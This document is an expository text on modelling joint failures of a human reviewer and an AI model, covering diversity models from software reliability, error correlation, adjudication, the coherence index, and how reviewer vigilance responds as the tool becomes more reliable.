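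Suppose there is a 50% chance that a client brings forward the delivery date for both programs. On a certain case, each program fails with probability 10% if the teams have plenty of time and 30% if they have to hurry, so each has a 20% chance of failing overall. Once the delivery date is known, the failures on this case are independent, so the chance that both fail is 1% with plenty of time and 9% in a hurry. The average is 5%, which is higher than the 4% given by multiplying 20% by 20%.

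Write c(x) for this extra amount on case x, here 0.01. It is the covariance between the two teams' failure probabilities on that one case, taken over the ways the common influence might turn out. Averaging over all cases then gives

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB) + E[c].

The first covariance arises because cases differ, and the second because projects can turn out differently. When two teams use the same method and share a test suite, c(x) is the variance that Popov and Littlewood found.

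The second term can also be negative. Suppose teams can use one of two algorithms, and on a certain case the first leads to a failure 40% of the time and the second never does. If each team tosses a coin to choose its algorithm, each program has a 20% chance of failing on this case, and both fail with probability 4%. If the project manager instead has one team toss a coin and gives the other team the remaining algorithm, each program still has a 20% chance of failing, but they never fail together on this case. Salako and Strigini suggest using this kind of rule to improve a pair by making the developments depend on each other.

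They also worked out when it helps to replace one common influence with two separate ones that have the same probabilities, such as two randomly generated test suites instead of one. If both teams use the same method, the change never makes the average joint failure rate worse. The same is true if their methods differ, as long as the influence tends to help or hinder both teams together, as a delivery date does. The comparison holds only if each program is as reliable as before. Dropping a shared test suite without replacing it would also remove a common influence, but the programs would probably contain more faults.

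One of Littlewood and Miller's results still holds in this extension, even with common influences. If two programs built by method A fail together as often as two built by method B, a mixed pair is no worse on average.

Conversations between teams can clear up errors in the specification or spread misunderstandings, and Salako and Strigini have no general rule for them. Boeing decided against separately written software versions for its 777 aircraft because isolating the teams would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which it considered an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Salako and Strigini object that this reasoning allows only complete isolation or a single program. Two programs from teams that talk to each other might, on average, make a more reliable system than either of those options.

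## What the models predict for a person and a trained model judging separately

Littlewood and colleagues list other uses for these equations, including estimating the chance that different people doing the same task make the same mistake. The Littlewood-Miller model fits a person and a trained model that judge the same cases separately, because they learned the task by different methods.

### Reviewers and training runs

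For people, the population is the pool of reviewers who might receive a case, such as the radiologists on a screening programme's rota. θH(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen reviewer gets case x wrong. This probability depends on both which reviewer is chosen and how well that reviewer is concentrating. θH is 0.5 if half the radiologists always miss a certain cancer and the other half never do, and also if every radiologist misses it half the time.

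For models, the population is the set of training runs that a developer might have carried out with the same "methodology", which consists of the model's design, its training data and the labels (correct answers) for that data. The model's initial settings and the order of its training examples are usually random, so two runs on the same data can produce models that fail on different cases. θM(x) is the share of possible runs whose models get case x wrong.

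If the reviewer and the model don't influence each other, then

P(both fail) = E[θH] × E[θM] + Cov(θH, θM).

This average over training runs could help a developer choose a method, but a hospital has one finished model. If that model is deterministic, it fails on a fixed set of cases, and the formula becomes simpler:

P(both fail) = PM × (people's average failure rate on the cases the model gets wrong).

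PM is the model's failure rate, and the average weights each case by how often it occurs. The coincident-failure ratio is people's failure rate on the cases the model gets wrong divided by their failure rate on all cases.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) put 544 short questions to 18 models, six times each. The questions came in groups of four similar ones, and the strictest score was the chance that a model would answer all four correctly four times each. About half the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. When a model's answers vary like this, the average in the formula must also weight each case by the model's probability of failing on it.

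### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Let 90% of cases be ordinary and 10% hard, with all cases of one type equally difficult for people:

| | Ordinary cases | Hard cases | All cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model fails | 2% | 30% | 4.8% |
| Reviewer fails | 5% | 40% | 8.5% |
| Both fail | 0.1% | 12% | 1.29% |

Assuming independence gives a joint failure rate of 0.41%, less than a third of the true rate of 1.29%. The formula for a single model also gives the true rate. Hard cases make up 62.5% of the model's errors, so people fail on 26.9% of the cases it gets wrong. The model's error rate is 4.8%, and 4.8% × 26.9% = 1.29%.

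Now suppose that people and the model each find a different tenth of the cases hard, and the other 80% are ordinary for both. Their separate failure rates don't change, but they now fail together on only 0.31% of cases, less than if their failures were independent.

A developer could instead try to improve the original model. The table compares two improvements that lower the model's own failure rate by the same amount:

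| Model | Fails on ordinary cases | Fails on hard cases | Fails overall | Both fail | Coincident-failure ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2% | 30% | 4.8% | 1.29% | 3.2 |
| Better on ordinary cases | 0.2% | 30% | 3.2% | 1.21% | 4.5 |
| Better on hard cases | 2% | 13.8% | 3.2% | 0.64% | 2.4 |

Cutting the model's failures on ordinary cases tenfold lowers its overall failure rate by a third but the joint failure rate by only 6%, because people already catch most of the ordinary cases that the model misses. The coincident-failure ratio rises because the joint rate predicted under independence falls faster than the joint rate itself. If the same reduction in the model's overall failure rate came from hard cases instead, the joint rate would halve.

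A model with the same overall failure rate of 4.8% would fail together with a reviewer 0.24% of the time if all its errors were on ordinary cases, and 1.92% of the time if they were all on hard cases.

In the example, two reviewers would both fail on 1.83% of cases, and two models from separate training runs on 0.94%. The two models fail together less often than the mixed pair, which favors replacing the person with a second model. This follows from Salako's result for programs, because the original model is better than the reviewers on both types of case. But if people and models find different tenths of the cases hard, the mixed pair does best, with both failing on 0.31%. The 0.94% also assumes that the two training runs had no common influences.

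### Lapses and systematic difficulty

Strigini and colleagues distinguish two benefits of a second judgement. Repeating a task protects against random errors, and having a different judge repeat it may also protect against errors that certain cases tend to cause.

Call an error a *lapse* if it is equally likely on every case, as when a reviewer is briefly distracted. Suppose a reviewer lapses with probability ℓ and otherwise fails on case x with probability s(x). Then

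h(x) = ℓ + (1 − ℓ) × s(x), and cov(h, m) = (1 − ℓ) × cov(s, m).

Lapses raise the reviewer's failure rate but slightly reduce the covariance, because the difficulty of the case makes no difference during a lapse.

If all the reviewers' failures on ordinary cases in the worked example are lapses, ℓ is 5%. Without lapses, reviewers would fail on no ordinary cases and 36.8% of hard ones. Their own failure rate would fall by more than half, from 8.5% to 3.7%, but the joint rate would fall only from 1.29% to 1.11%. The model already catches most of the cases on which a reviewer lapses, so better rest or shorter shifts would reduce failures less for the pair than for a reviewer working alone.

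Even very easy questions produce such errors. For *Humanity's First Exam*, four people answered each of 136 questions with pen and paper, and 50 of the 544 answers were wrong. Graders attributed all 50 errors to the person rather than to a faulty question. But the benchmark includes only questions that at least three of the four people answered correctly, which excludes most questions that are systematically hard for people.

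An error is a lapse in this sense only if it is equally likely on every case, whatever it feels like to the reviewer. If reviewers lose concentration over long documents and models also do worse on them, document length adds to the covariance.

### When the input lacks the information

If a tumour leaves no trace on a mammogram, both difficulty functions are close to 1, and a second reading can't help. If 1% of cancers are like this and the rest follow the worked example, the joint miss rate rises from 1.29% to 2.28%. More readers or a better model could reduce that rate, but never below 1%.

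It can be hard to tell whether a case really lacks the information. *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026) compared professional jury consultants with two models that predicted jurors' leanings. The consultants' majority vote and both models all misjudged a small group of jurors, and the study suggests that these jurors were inherently ambiguous. But the consultants and the models may all have overlooked the same clue.

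The remedy is functional diversity, which means giving one channel a separate source of information. In breast screening, the radiologist might also have an ultrasound scan. If ultrasound revealed nine out of ten of the tumours that are invisible on a mammogram, the lower limit on joint misses would drop from 1% to 0.1%.

A slightly different version of the same input gives less assurance. Ammann and Knight reran programs from the Knight-Leveson experiment on inputs slightly different from ones that had made them fail. Littlewood and colleagues report that the chance of failing again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. Similarly, a second mammogram from another angle might reveal one tumour but not another.

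Different sources can also be difficult for the same reason. A very small tumour may be hard to find in both an X-ray and an ultrasound image, so the covariance can stay positive. As with reactor sensors, the person and the model can still make the same mistake in interpreting separate sources.

### Shared labels, guidelines and training text

Many models learn from labels that people supplied. If most people misjudge a certain type of case, the labels for those cases will usually be wrong, and a model trained to reproduce them will learn the mistake.

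Suppose 70% of people misjudge each case in a certain 3% of cases, and 5% of people misjudge each of the others. A model that perfectly learns the most common label for each case is wrong on all of that 3% and right on everything else. Its failure rate of 3% is less than half the people's 7%, but it is a weaker partner than that suggests because it fails only on cases that most people also misjudge. A person and this model are both wrong on 2.1% of cases, ten times as often as they would be if their failures were independent. A test that used the same people's labels as the correct answers wouldn't reveal these shared failures.

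Biopsy labels avoid this problem for biopsied tumours, but a tumour that nobody noticed has no biopsy, and the breast may be labelled healthy in the training data.

A shared guideline can have a similar effect. If radiologists learn from a guideline that a certain pattern is harmless, and a developer uses the same guideline to label training images, both the radiologists and the model will tend to clear cases where the guideline is wrong. If the guideline is fixed, the two difficulty functions already include its effect. If it could have been different, it is a common influence in Salako and Strigini's sense and adds their second covariance term.

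Models that learn from human writing can pick up its mistakes without anyone labelling a case. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reviews evidence from programming, where models learn from public code that contains security flaws. In one analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, at least 62% were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same errors. A human reviewer who learned from similar code may be used to the same flaws and overlook them. Using a model from a different company may not help much, because companies train on overlapping public data.

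Ghanem recommends tools that don't learn from examples, such as programs that check code for particular kinds of memory error. These tools provide an independent check, but only for the faults they cover. They also compare the code with a stated requirement, so if the requirement is wrong, the person, the model and the tool can all approve code that does the wrong thing.

### Whether people and models fail differently

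People share textbooks, courses and habits, and the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment made mistakes on the same inputs even though they worked separately. This raises the question of why a person should be a better partner for a model than another model would be.

Ghanem replies that how often a mixed pair fails together depends on the covariance between the person and the model, not on people's tendency to fail like one another. People and models learn by different processes, from different data and for different purposes, so Ghanem expects them to have less in common than two models do. The evidence comes from deliberate attacks. Small changes to an image that reliably fool a model measurably affect people only when people have very little time to look, and even then the effect is much weaker. Attackers who disguise malicious software from a model also have to preserve the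 software's harmful behaviour, which a human analyst can examine.

These attacks prove that some inputs are hard for models and easy for people. But attackers choose inputs for that reason, and the covariance depends on the cases that arrive in normal use. Ghanem accepts that somebody has to measure the covariance for each pair, and that a person who reads the model's verdict first may lose whatever independence they had.

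In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 members of the public and four models, separately, whether the same set of images was real or AI-generated. The images were photographs of the kind used in civil disputes. Across images, the correlation in accuracy was 0.66 to 0.84 between two models but only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and a model. People did worst on receipts and lists (60.8% correct), which were the best model's strongest category (90.0%).

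This supports Ghanem's expectation but not the idea that people and models fail independently. Both did worse on the same image generators. People caught 93.0% of the fakes from the easiest generator and 48.5% from the hardest, and the models on average caught 97.6% and 5.9%. If people and an average model failed independently on images from any one generator, both would miss 25.5% of the fakes across all six. That is more than the 19.5% given by multiplying their overall miss rates, because the generators differ in difficulty.

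The low correlation also partly reflects random errors. People did little better than chance on images from the hardest generators. Random errors make individual answers less correlated, even if people and models find the same images difficult.

Computer vision researchers often use a measure called *error consistency*. It compares how often two judges are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen if they failed independently. A value of 0 means that they fail independently, and 1 means that they always fail on the same images. *LAION-C* (2025) found values of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and models on images unlike those the models had trained on, and concluded that people and models make different mistakes.

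When each channel is reliable, those values can mean a large excess of joint failures, even though they may look low. With the separate failure rates in the worked example, an error consistency of 0.15 would mean 3.3 times as many joint failures as independence predicts, and 0.45 would mean 7.9 times as many. The ratio would be much closer to 1 on a test where both channels often fail.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out that error consistency is a rescaled covariance, and that a model's accuracy doesn't determine it. In its tests of how models group the parts of an image, the model SigLIP was more accurate than people, and its successes correlated at 0.53 with people's accuracy on each item. For Claude Opus 4.6, the correlation was 0.81. The overlap between a person's errors and a model's can therefore depend as much on which model is used as on the use of a model at all.

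The mix of tasks also matters. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues gave people and GPT-5-mini, a small language model, the same questions from several benchmarks. The model answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and the people's majority answer was correct on 49.9%. The model was wrong and the majority right on only 8.9%, so both were wrong on about 22%, compared with the 16% expected if their errors were independent.

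Littlewood and colleagues show how to split such an excess into parts that arise between and within classes of cases. If each benchmark is treated as a class and failures within it are assumed to be independent, the joint failure rate would be 19%. About half of the excess therefore comes from differences between the benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, people got 12.5% right and the model 19.3%. Xu and colleagues nevertheless describe human and AI errors as systematically non-overlapping across types of task. There may be some useful differences, but they are too small to make the overall covariance negative.

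The evidence from forecasting is also mixed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' language models on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. So people's errors may be less alike than models' errors. But Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found correlations between people's errors and those of GPT-5 models of 0.96 on one set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of social science results. An event that nobody could have foreseen pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction.

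Byun and Wilder also tried to force diversity by changing the model's instructions, for example by asking it to look for factors that people might have missed. Only one of their 12 combinations of instruction and task turned a positive correlation negative. In that case, they asked the model to argue against the usual view, and the correlation on the social science predictions fell from 0.22 to −0.34. The model's predictions became less accurate, but combining them with people's predictions gave a slightly better result than before.

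### What correlation does to a team's accuracy

Joint failure is not the only limit on a pair's accuracy, because an adjudicator also has to choose an answer when the two disagree.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, derive bounds for rules that make this choice using each side's stated confidence. The bounds do depend on the correlation between errors, ρ. If the separate failure rates are eH and eM, then

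P(both fail) = eH × eM + ρ × √(eH × (1 − eH) × eM × (1 − eM)).

The second term is the covariance again. In the worked example, ρ is only 0.15, although the person and the model fail together 3.2 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

By the main theorem, a confidence-based rule can be more accurate than the better of the two judges if ρ is below a threshold, but no such rule can if ρ is above it. For two equally accurate judges who are right only slightly more than half the time, the threshold is roughly their accuracy. The threshold is lower when there are more than two possible answers. Guo and colleagues checked the theorem on 4,000 pairings of a person and a model that sorted images into 16 categories. Pairs below the threshold gained an average of 4.2 percentage points over their better member, and the others made no significant gain.

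This threshold is of little use for reliable judges. For two judges who are each right 80% of the time, the paper's fuller formula gives a threshold of 3.2, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. The paper also says that near-perfect judges benefit from teamwork only if they are almost uncorrelated, which contradicts a threshold that rises with accuracy.

The same paper also shows a simpler result, which holds at any level of accuracy. When there are only two possible answers and a coin toss settles each disagreement, the team's accuracy is the average of the two judges' accuracies, however correlated their errors are. In the worked example, the reviewer and the model disagree on 10.7% of cases. Tossing a coin would give a failure rate of 6.65%, worse than the model's 4.8% on its own. For the pair to beat the model alone, an adjudicator has to settle more than two-thirds of the disagreements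 correctly.

In Byun and Wilder's main analysis, a person and a model each estimate a quantity, and the person knows only that the model's estimates have at least some minimum relationship to the truth. If the person's and the model's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, some rule for combining the estimates is guaranteed to be more accurate than the person's own estimates. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee requires a better model or a less accurate person, and this requirement becomes stricter as the correlation increases. A person who knew how all the errors were related could benefit from any new information in the model's estimates.

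### Misses and false alarms

A pair can avoid the problem of choosing by acting whenever either channel raises a flag, as a reactor's protection system does. The price is more false alarms. If FH and FM are the separate false alarm rates, then

P(either raises a false alarm) = FH + FM − P(both raise one).

Overlap between the person's errors and the model's is harmful for misses but helpful for false alarms. If both raise false alarms on the same healthy women, the pair recalls fewer women in total than if they raise them on different women.

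Suppose the failures in the worked example are misses, and a programme screens 10,000 women, 70 of whom have cancer. The reviewer raises a false alarm for 4% of healthy women, the model for 6%, and both for 1%. If the programme recalled every woman flagged by either the reviewer or the model, it would find about five more cancers than the reviewer would alone, but it would also recall about 500 more healthy women. If it recalled only those flagged by both, the false alarm rate would fall to 1%, but the miss rate would rise to 12%.

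The number of added false alarms depends on whether the person or the model is already in place. In the experiment with real and generated photographs, people rejected 35.8% of the real ones, while none of the four models rejected any. Adding one of these models to a person would therefore catch more fakes without adding false alarms. Adding a person to a model would also catch more fakes, but more than a third of the real photographs would be rejected.

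The cases that cause misses can differ from those that cause false alarms, which is another reason to model the two errors separately. People in Tan and colleagues' study were suspicious of receipts and lists in general. They wrongly rejected 51.3% of the real ones, the highest rate for any category, but missed only 29.1% of the fake ones, one of the lowest rates.

The models in that experiment had the opposite tendency and called most images real. When images were ranked by how strongly the best model's answers and confidence scores indicated a fake, a fake ranked above a real image 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people. Lowering the threshold for calling an image fake could therefore have caught more fakes, with some added false alarms. Strigini and colleagues note that designers can often reduce misses greatly this way. When two models are each paired with the same reviewer, the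 pairs' joint miss rates are therefore comparable only if their false alarm rates are similar.

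## What changes when the person sees the model's output

Once the person sees the model's output, conditional independence can fail. In the earlier example, a radiologist working alone misses a certain cancer in 30% of readings, and a model misses it in 20% of scans. If the model doesn't mark the cancer, the radiologist's miss probability rises to 60%. Suppose a mark lowers it to 10%. The radiologist's overall miss rate on this film then falls to 20% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60%). But both miss the cancer 12% of the time, three times the 4% expected if their misses were independent (20% × 20%).

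The system's miss rate also changes from the joint miss rate to the radiologist's miss rate, because the radiologist has the final say. For this cancer that rate is 20%, which includes the 8% of readings in which the model marks the cancer and the radiologist dismisses the mark.

A deterministic model either always fails on a given film or never does, so conditional independence holds trivially. But h(x) is now the probability that the person fails on that film after seeing the model's particular output, whether right or wrong. An analyst can't estimate h(x) from data on people who worked without the model.

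### The reader as adjudicator

In fault-tolerant software, the adjudicator is separate from the programs it judges. Powell and colleagues describe two kinds: a vote on all the programs' results, and an acceptance test that checks one program's result and runs another program if the result fails. A person who uses a decision-support tool is both a channel and the adjudicator, so they have to settle disagreements between their own answer and the tool's.

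Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for the accuracy of such a person, who is assumed to keep any answer that the model shares. Rewritten for failures, and without their assumption that the two err independently, it is

P(final decision wrong) = P(both wrong) + P(only the model wrong) × (share of wrong advice adopted) + P(only the person wrong) × (share of correct advice rejected).

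A perfect adjudicator would never discard a correct answer, so the last two terms would be zero. Across ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the advice adopted it only 34% of the time when it was correct, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when the advice was wrong. In the earlier example, the reviewer fails on 8.5% of cases, the model on 4.8% and both on 1.29%. If that reviewer handled advice in the same way, the final failure rate would be 6.75%, which is about five times the joint failure rate and higher than the model's own rate. In most of these failures, the reviewer would have rejected correct advice.

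*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a general condition that explains this result. If the person always keeps an answer that the model agrees with, the final decisions are more accurate than the model's only if the person is right more than half the time when overruling it. In the example, the reviewer overrules the model on 7.6% of cases and is right in 37% of them.

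People may also misjudge how much the model's opinion is worth. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes research by Alex Moehring of Purdue University on radiologists using a diagnostic tool. The radiologists gave the tool's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement, and they did not account for the fact that they and the tool often had the same information. If both have read the same blurred film, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had a separate source. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this mistake as "correlation neglect".

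Berger and colleagues propose keeping the first person and the model apart and asking a second person, also uninfluenced by the model, to settle disagreements. This makes conditional independence a reasonable assumption again. If the second reviewer in the worked example has the same failure probabilities as the first, this arrangement fails on 3.4% of cases, about half as many as the advised reviewer, but it needs the second reviewer for 10.7% of cases.

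### The parallel model

Strigini and colleagues first tried to describe a mammogram reader and a computer aid as two separate channels. The aid processes a digitised copy of the film and puts prompts on features the reader should examine, but it doesn't suggest whether to recall the woman. They therefore split the reader's job into *detection*, which means noticing the relevant features, and *classification*, which means deciding whether those features probably indicate cancer.

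If readers examine the film alone before looking at the prompts, as the designers intended, detection is a one-out-of-two system, because the reader will examine a feature that either of them picks out. Classification depends on the reader alone. Let D be the probability that both overlook the relevant features, and C the probability that the reader misclassifies features that at least one of them has picked out. Then

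P(system misses the cancer) = D + (1 − D) × C.

For example, suppose the tool overlooks the relevant features in 10% of cancers, the reader overlooks them in 20%, and C is 15%. A reader working alone would miss 32% of cancers. If the reader uses the tool and their detection failures are independent, D is 2% and the system misses 16.7%. If the covariance between the detection failures is 0.03, D rises to 5% and the system misses about 19%.

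An analyst could estimate each part of this model separately, as engineers do with hardware, and could use the abundant data on unaided readers. But Strigini and colleagues concluded that they needed a more general model. They didn't expect the detection failures to be independent, and it wasn't clear that anyone could estimate the covariance. Readers may not consciously detect first and classify second, so an observer can't easily tell which step went wrong. The tool's presence might change how well readers perform either step, which would make data on unaided readers misleading. Readers might also classify a feature differently depending on whether they or the tool had found it. In that case, even conditional independence would fail.

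Later research by the same group supported these doubts. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues report in *Computer Aided Detection* that readers judged many lesions more suspicious when they saw the tool's prompts, including lesions they also considered without the tool. The paper also cites observations of readers who treated a missing prompt as evidence against recalling a woman.

They suggest that a tool could affect a first reading even when the reader follows the procedure exactly. A reader who would normally recall a woman because of an ambiguous film might provisionally decide against it, knowing that the prompts are still to come. If no prompt appears, the decision stands and the woman is not recalled, even though the reader changed no decision because of the tool's output.

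### The sequential model

The second model of Strigini and colleagues makes no assumption about how the tool affects the reader. The tool processes the film first, and the reader then decides with both the film and the prompts in view. Three probabilities describe each case x:

- m(x), the probability that the tool fails;
- r(x), the probability that the reader fails when the tool is right;
- w(x), the probability that the reader fails when the tool is wrong.

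The reader's decision is the system's decision, so

P(system fails, given case x) = r(x) × (1 − m(x)) + w(x) × m(x).

The *coherence index*, t(x), is the difference w(x) − r(x). Substituting r(x) + t(x) for w(x) gives

P(system fails, given case x) = r(x) + m(x) × t(x).

Averaging over the case profile, and splitting the average of the product in the usual way, gives their main result:

P(system fails) = E[r] + E[m] × E[t] + Cov(m, t).

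If the coherence index t(x) is 1, the reader is right exactly when the tool is. If it is 0, the reader fails equally often whether the tool is right or wrong, but the tool may still affect how often the reader fails. For example, readers who mistrust a tool and ignore its prompts have an index of 0, but the prompts may distract them and make them worse than they would be alone. The index doesn't measure how much a perfect tool would help an unaided reader, because a reader with wrong advice may do better or worse than one with none.

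The covariance here is positive if the tool tends to fail on the cases where its failure makes the most difference to the reader's chance of failing, whereas the covariance in the Littlewood-Miller model is positive if the same cases tend to be difficult for both the reader and the tool. Two tools with the same average failure rate can therefore produce different results with the same readers.

### How much a better tool can help

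Strigini and colleagues illustrated the model with two classes of cancers. The numbers don't describe a real tool, although the researchers considered their orders of magnitude realistic.

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of cancers in the trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cancers in the field | 90% | 10% |
| Tool fails, m | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Reader fails when the tool is right, r | 0.14 | 0.40 |
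| Reader fails when the tool is wrong, w | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Coherence index, t | 0.04 | 0.50 |

The system misses 0.14 + 0.07 × 0.04 = 0.143 of the easy cancers and 0.40 + 0.41 × 0.50 = 0.605 of the difficult ones. Weighting these rates by the shares of easy and difficult cancers gives an overall miss rate of 0.235 in the trial and 0.189 in the field, where difficult cancers are rarer. A hospital that used the trial figure as its forecast would overestimate its misses by about a quarter.

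Suppose the designers can make the tool fail a tenth as often on one of the two classes. The last row of the next table adds a tool that never fails.

| Tool | Tool's own miss rate, field | System's miss rate, trial | System's miss rate, field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.104 | 0.235 | 0.189 |
| Ten times better on easy cancers | 0.047 | 0.233 | 0.187 |
| Ten times better on difficult cancers | 0.067 | 0.198 | 0.171 |
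| Perfect | 0 | 0.192 | 0.166 |

The improvement on easy cancers more than halves the tool's miss rate in the field but barely reduces the system's. On these cancers the reader fails almost as often when the tool is right (14%) as when it is wrong (18%), so the extra correct prompts prevent few misses. The improvement on difficult cancers reduces the tool's miss rate by less, but reduces the system's by about eight times as much. For any class of cases, the benefit is the class's share of the profile, times the reduction in the tool's failure rate, times t, the difference between the reader's failure rates when the tool is wrong and when it is right. Designers should therefore try to improve the tool on cases that are reasonably frequent and have a high t.

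The perfect tool reaches the floor, E[r], which is 0.166 in the field. Nearly nine-tenths of the original system's misses would remain, because readers sometimes dismiss a cancer that the tool has correctly prompted. No improvement to the tool can lower the floor unless it also changes how readers respond to correct output. (If t were negative for some cases, a better tool would make the system worse on them.)

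Alberdi and colleagues cite a study in which a commercial tool produced an average of 2.06 false prompts per case. Readers therefore have to dismiss most prompts, and they sometimes dismiss a correct one. Recalling every woman with a prompt would eliminate these misses, but it would cause an intolerable number of false alarms.

In the field, the three terms of the formula are 0.166 for E[r], 0.009 for the product of the averages and 0.014 for the covariance. An analyst who left out the covariance would underestimate, by more than half, the part of the miss rate that a better tool could remove. E[r] is higher than the miss rate an observer would record among the cancers the tool gets right, which is 0.157, because E[r] is an average over all cancers and the ones the tool gets right include a larger share of easy ones.

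### Difficulty that looks like influence

These calculations treat every case in a class as equally hard. A trial can't measure three probabilities for each film, so analysts have to group similar films into classes. Any differences in difficulty within a class can make the tool look more influential than it is.

Suppose that half the cancers in a class are clear and half are faint, but nobody has recorded which is which, and that the reader ignores the tool. The reader misses 10% of the clear cancers and 90% of the faint ones, while the tool misses 10% and 70%. Over the whole class, the reader misses 50% of cancers and the tool misses 40%. The reader misses 80% of the cancers that the tool misses, which are mostly faint, and 30% of those it catches, which are mostly clear. The class therefore has a coherence index of 0.5, the same as the difficult cancers above, even though the tool has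 no influence on the reader.

The distinction affects how much improving the tool would help. Even a perfect tool would leave the reader's misses in this class at 50%, whereas it would reduce them to 30% if the index of 0.5 came from influence. Strigini and colleagues prefer to call t(x), also known as an "importance index", a "coherence index", because a high value shows only that the reader and the tool tend to be right and wrong together. They warn that separating the two explanations may require a larger trial, and may not be feasible.

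One way to see how much of the index comes from difficulty is to record each person's judgement before and after showing the tool's output. Campagner and colleagues give counts from a study of this kind, in which 21 endoscopists diagnosed colorectal lesions in 504 video clips with a real tool. These are the error rates calculated from the counts:

| Endoscopists' errors | When the tool was wrong | When the tool was right | Difference |
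| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before seeing the output | 48% | 14% | 34 points |
| After seeing the output | 58% | 5.5% | 53 points |

The coherence index calculated from the final decisions alone is 0.53, but it was already 0.34 before the endoscopists saw any output, because the same clips were hard for them and for the tool. Seeing the output then raised the index by making the endoscopists more accurate when the tool was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This comparison may still not fully isolate the tool's influence, since people who expect help may judge differently before they receive it.

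An experimenter who controls the model's output can show the same case to some people with correct output and to others with incorrect output, so the case is equally difficult for both groups.

### When readers adapt to a better tool

The forecast for an improved tool also assumes that r(x) and w(x) stay the same. Strigini and colleagues expected this to hold for small changes, but warned that readers might unconsciously become less attentive if a tool seemed more dependable. In their example, improving the tool on difficult cancers lowers the miss rate in the field from 0.189 to 0.171. Nearly all of that gain would disappear if readers missed two percentage points more of the easy cancers, whatever the tool's output.

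They also gave a reason why readers might not adapt. Few screened women have cancer, and the tool misses only a fraction of those cancers, so a reader may see too few misses to notice that they have become rarer.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School assume the opposite, that reviewers know how reliable the tool is and respond rationally. They argue, as summarised in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises as the tool improves. Checking takes effort, and when errors are rare, nearly all of that effort goes into output that was already correct. Suppose that a careful check always catches an error and takes effort the reviewer values at $1, and that the employer pays a bonus for each correct final decision. If the tool errs once in 10 cases, a check raises the chance of earning the bonus by 10 percentage points,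 so the bonus must be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile. If the tool errs once in 1,000 cases, the bonus must be at least $1,000, and the employer has to pay it on almost every case.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) generalise this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. When pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the tool's error rate. Under any rule that bases pay only on accuracy, however elaborate, the required payment grows without limit as p approaches zero, although the lower bound they prove for this general case grows more slowly than 1/p.

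If the employer doesn't raise the pay, effort falls instead. Yin and colleagues illustrate their model with a simple case in which a reviewer who makes effort e, between 0 and 1, catches a share e of the tool's errors at a personal cost of e²/2. With pay of R for each correct final decision, a little more effort raises expected pay at a rate of R × p and raises the cost at a rate of e. The reviewer therefore chooses e = R × p, up to a maximum of 1. If R is 5, the results are:

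| Tool's error rate | Errors the reviewer catches | Final error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 100% | 0% |
| 15% | 75% | 3.75% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 5% | 25% | 3.75% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.95% |

Reducing the tool's error rate from 20% to 10% makes the final decisions worse, because the reviewer goes from catching all of its errors to catching only half. Further improvement helps again, but by then the reviewer contributes little. In the sequential model, r is 0 and t is 1 − e, so t rises as the tool gets better. A forecast that held t at its old value would underestimate the final error rate.

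This argument depends on what reviewers know and care about. A radiologist has reasons other than pay for wanting to find a cancer, and may not know the tool's error rate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who divide limited effort among projects according to how capable they think the tool is. If they are right, the total output of successful projects rises as the tool improves. If they overrate the tool, they withdraw too much effort, and over some range a better tool lowers total output.

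Reviewers may also become worse at catching errors even when they try just as hard. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, which could raise w(x). Reviewers' skills may also fade. *The Institutional Window* (2026) describes a model in which people keep their unaided skill by working on cases themselves and learning from the tool's failures, so a more reliable tool gives them less to learn from. It estimates that, to preserve this skill, a radiology department would have to let its radiologists read more than nine in ten cases without decisive input from the tool.

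Employers can make checking worthwhile without making the tool less reliable. Yin and colleagues propose planting cases with deliberately wrong output, for which the employer knows the right answer, and paying the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. In their simple example, effort equals the share of planted cases multiplied by the bonus, whatever the tool's error rate. With 2% planted cases and a bonus of 25, the reviewer would catch half of the errors, at an average cost in bonuses of 0.25 per case. If the tool erred 1% of the time and the employer paid only for accuracy, the employer would have to pay 50 per correct decision to get the same effort. The planted errors have to resemble the tool's natural ones, because a reviewer who can recognise them could earn the bonus without checking the other cases.

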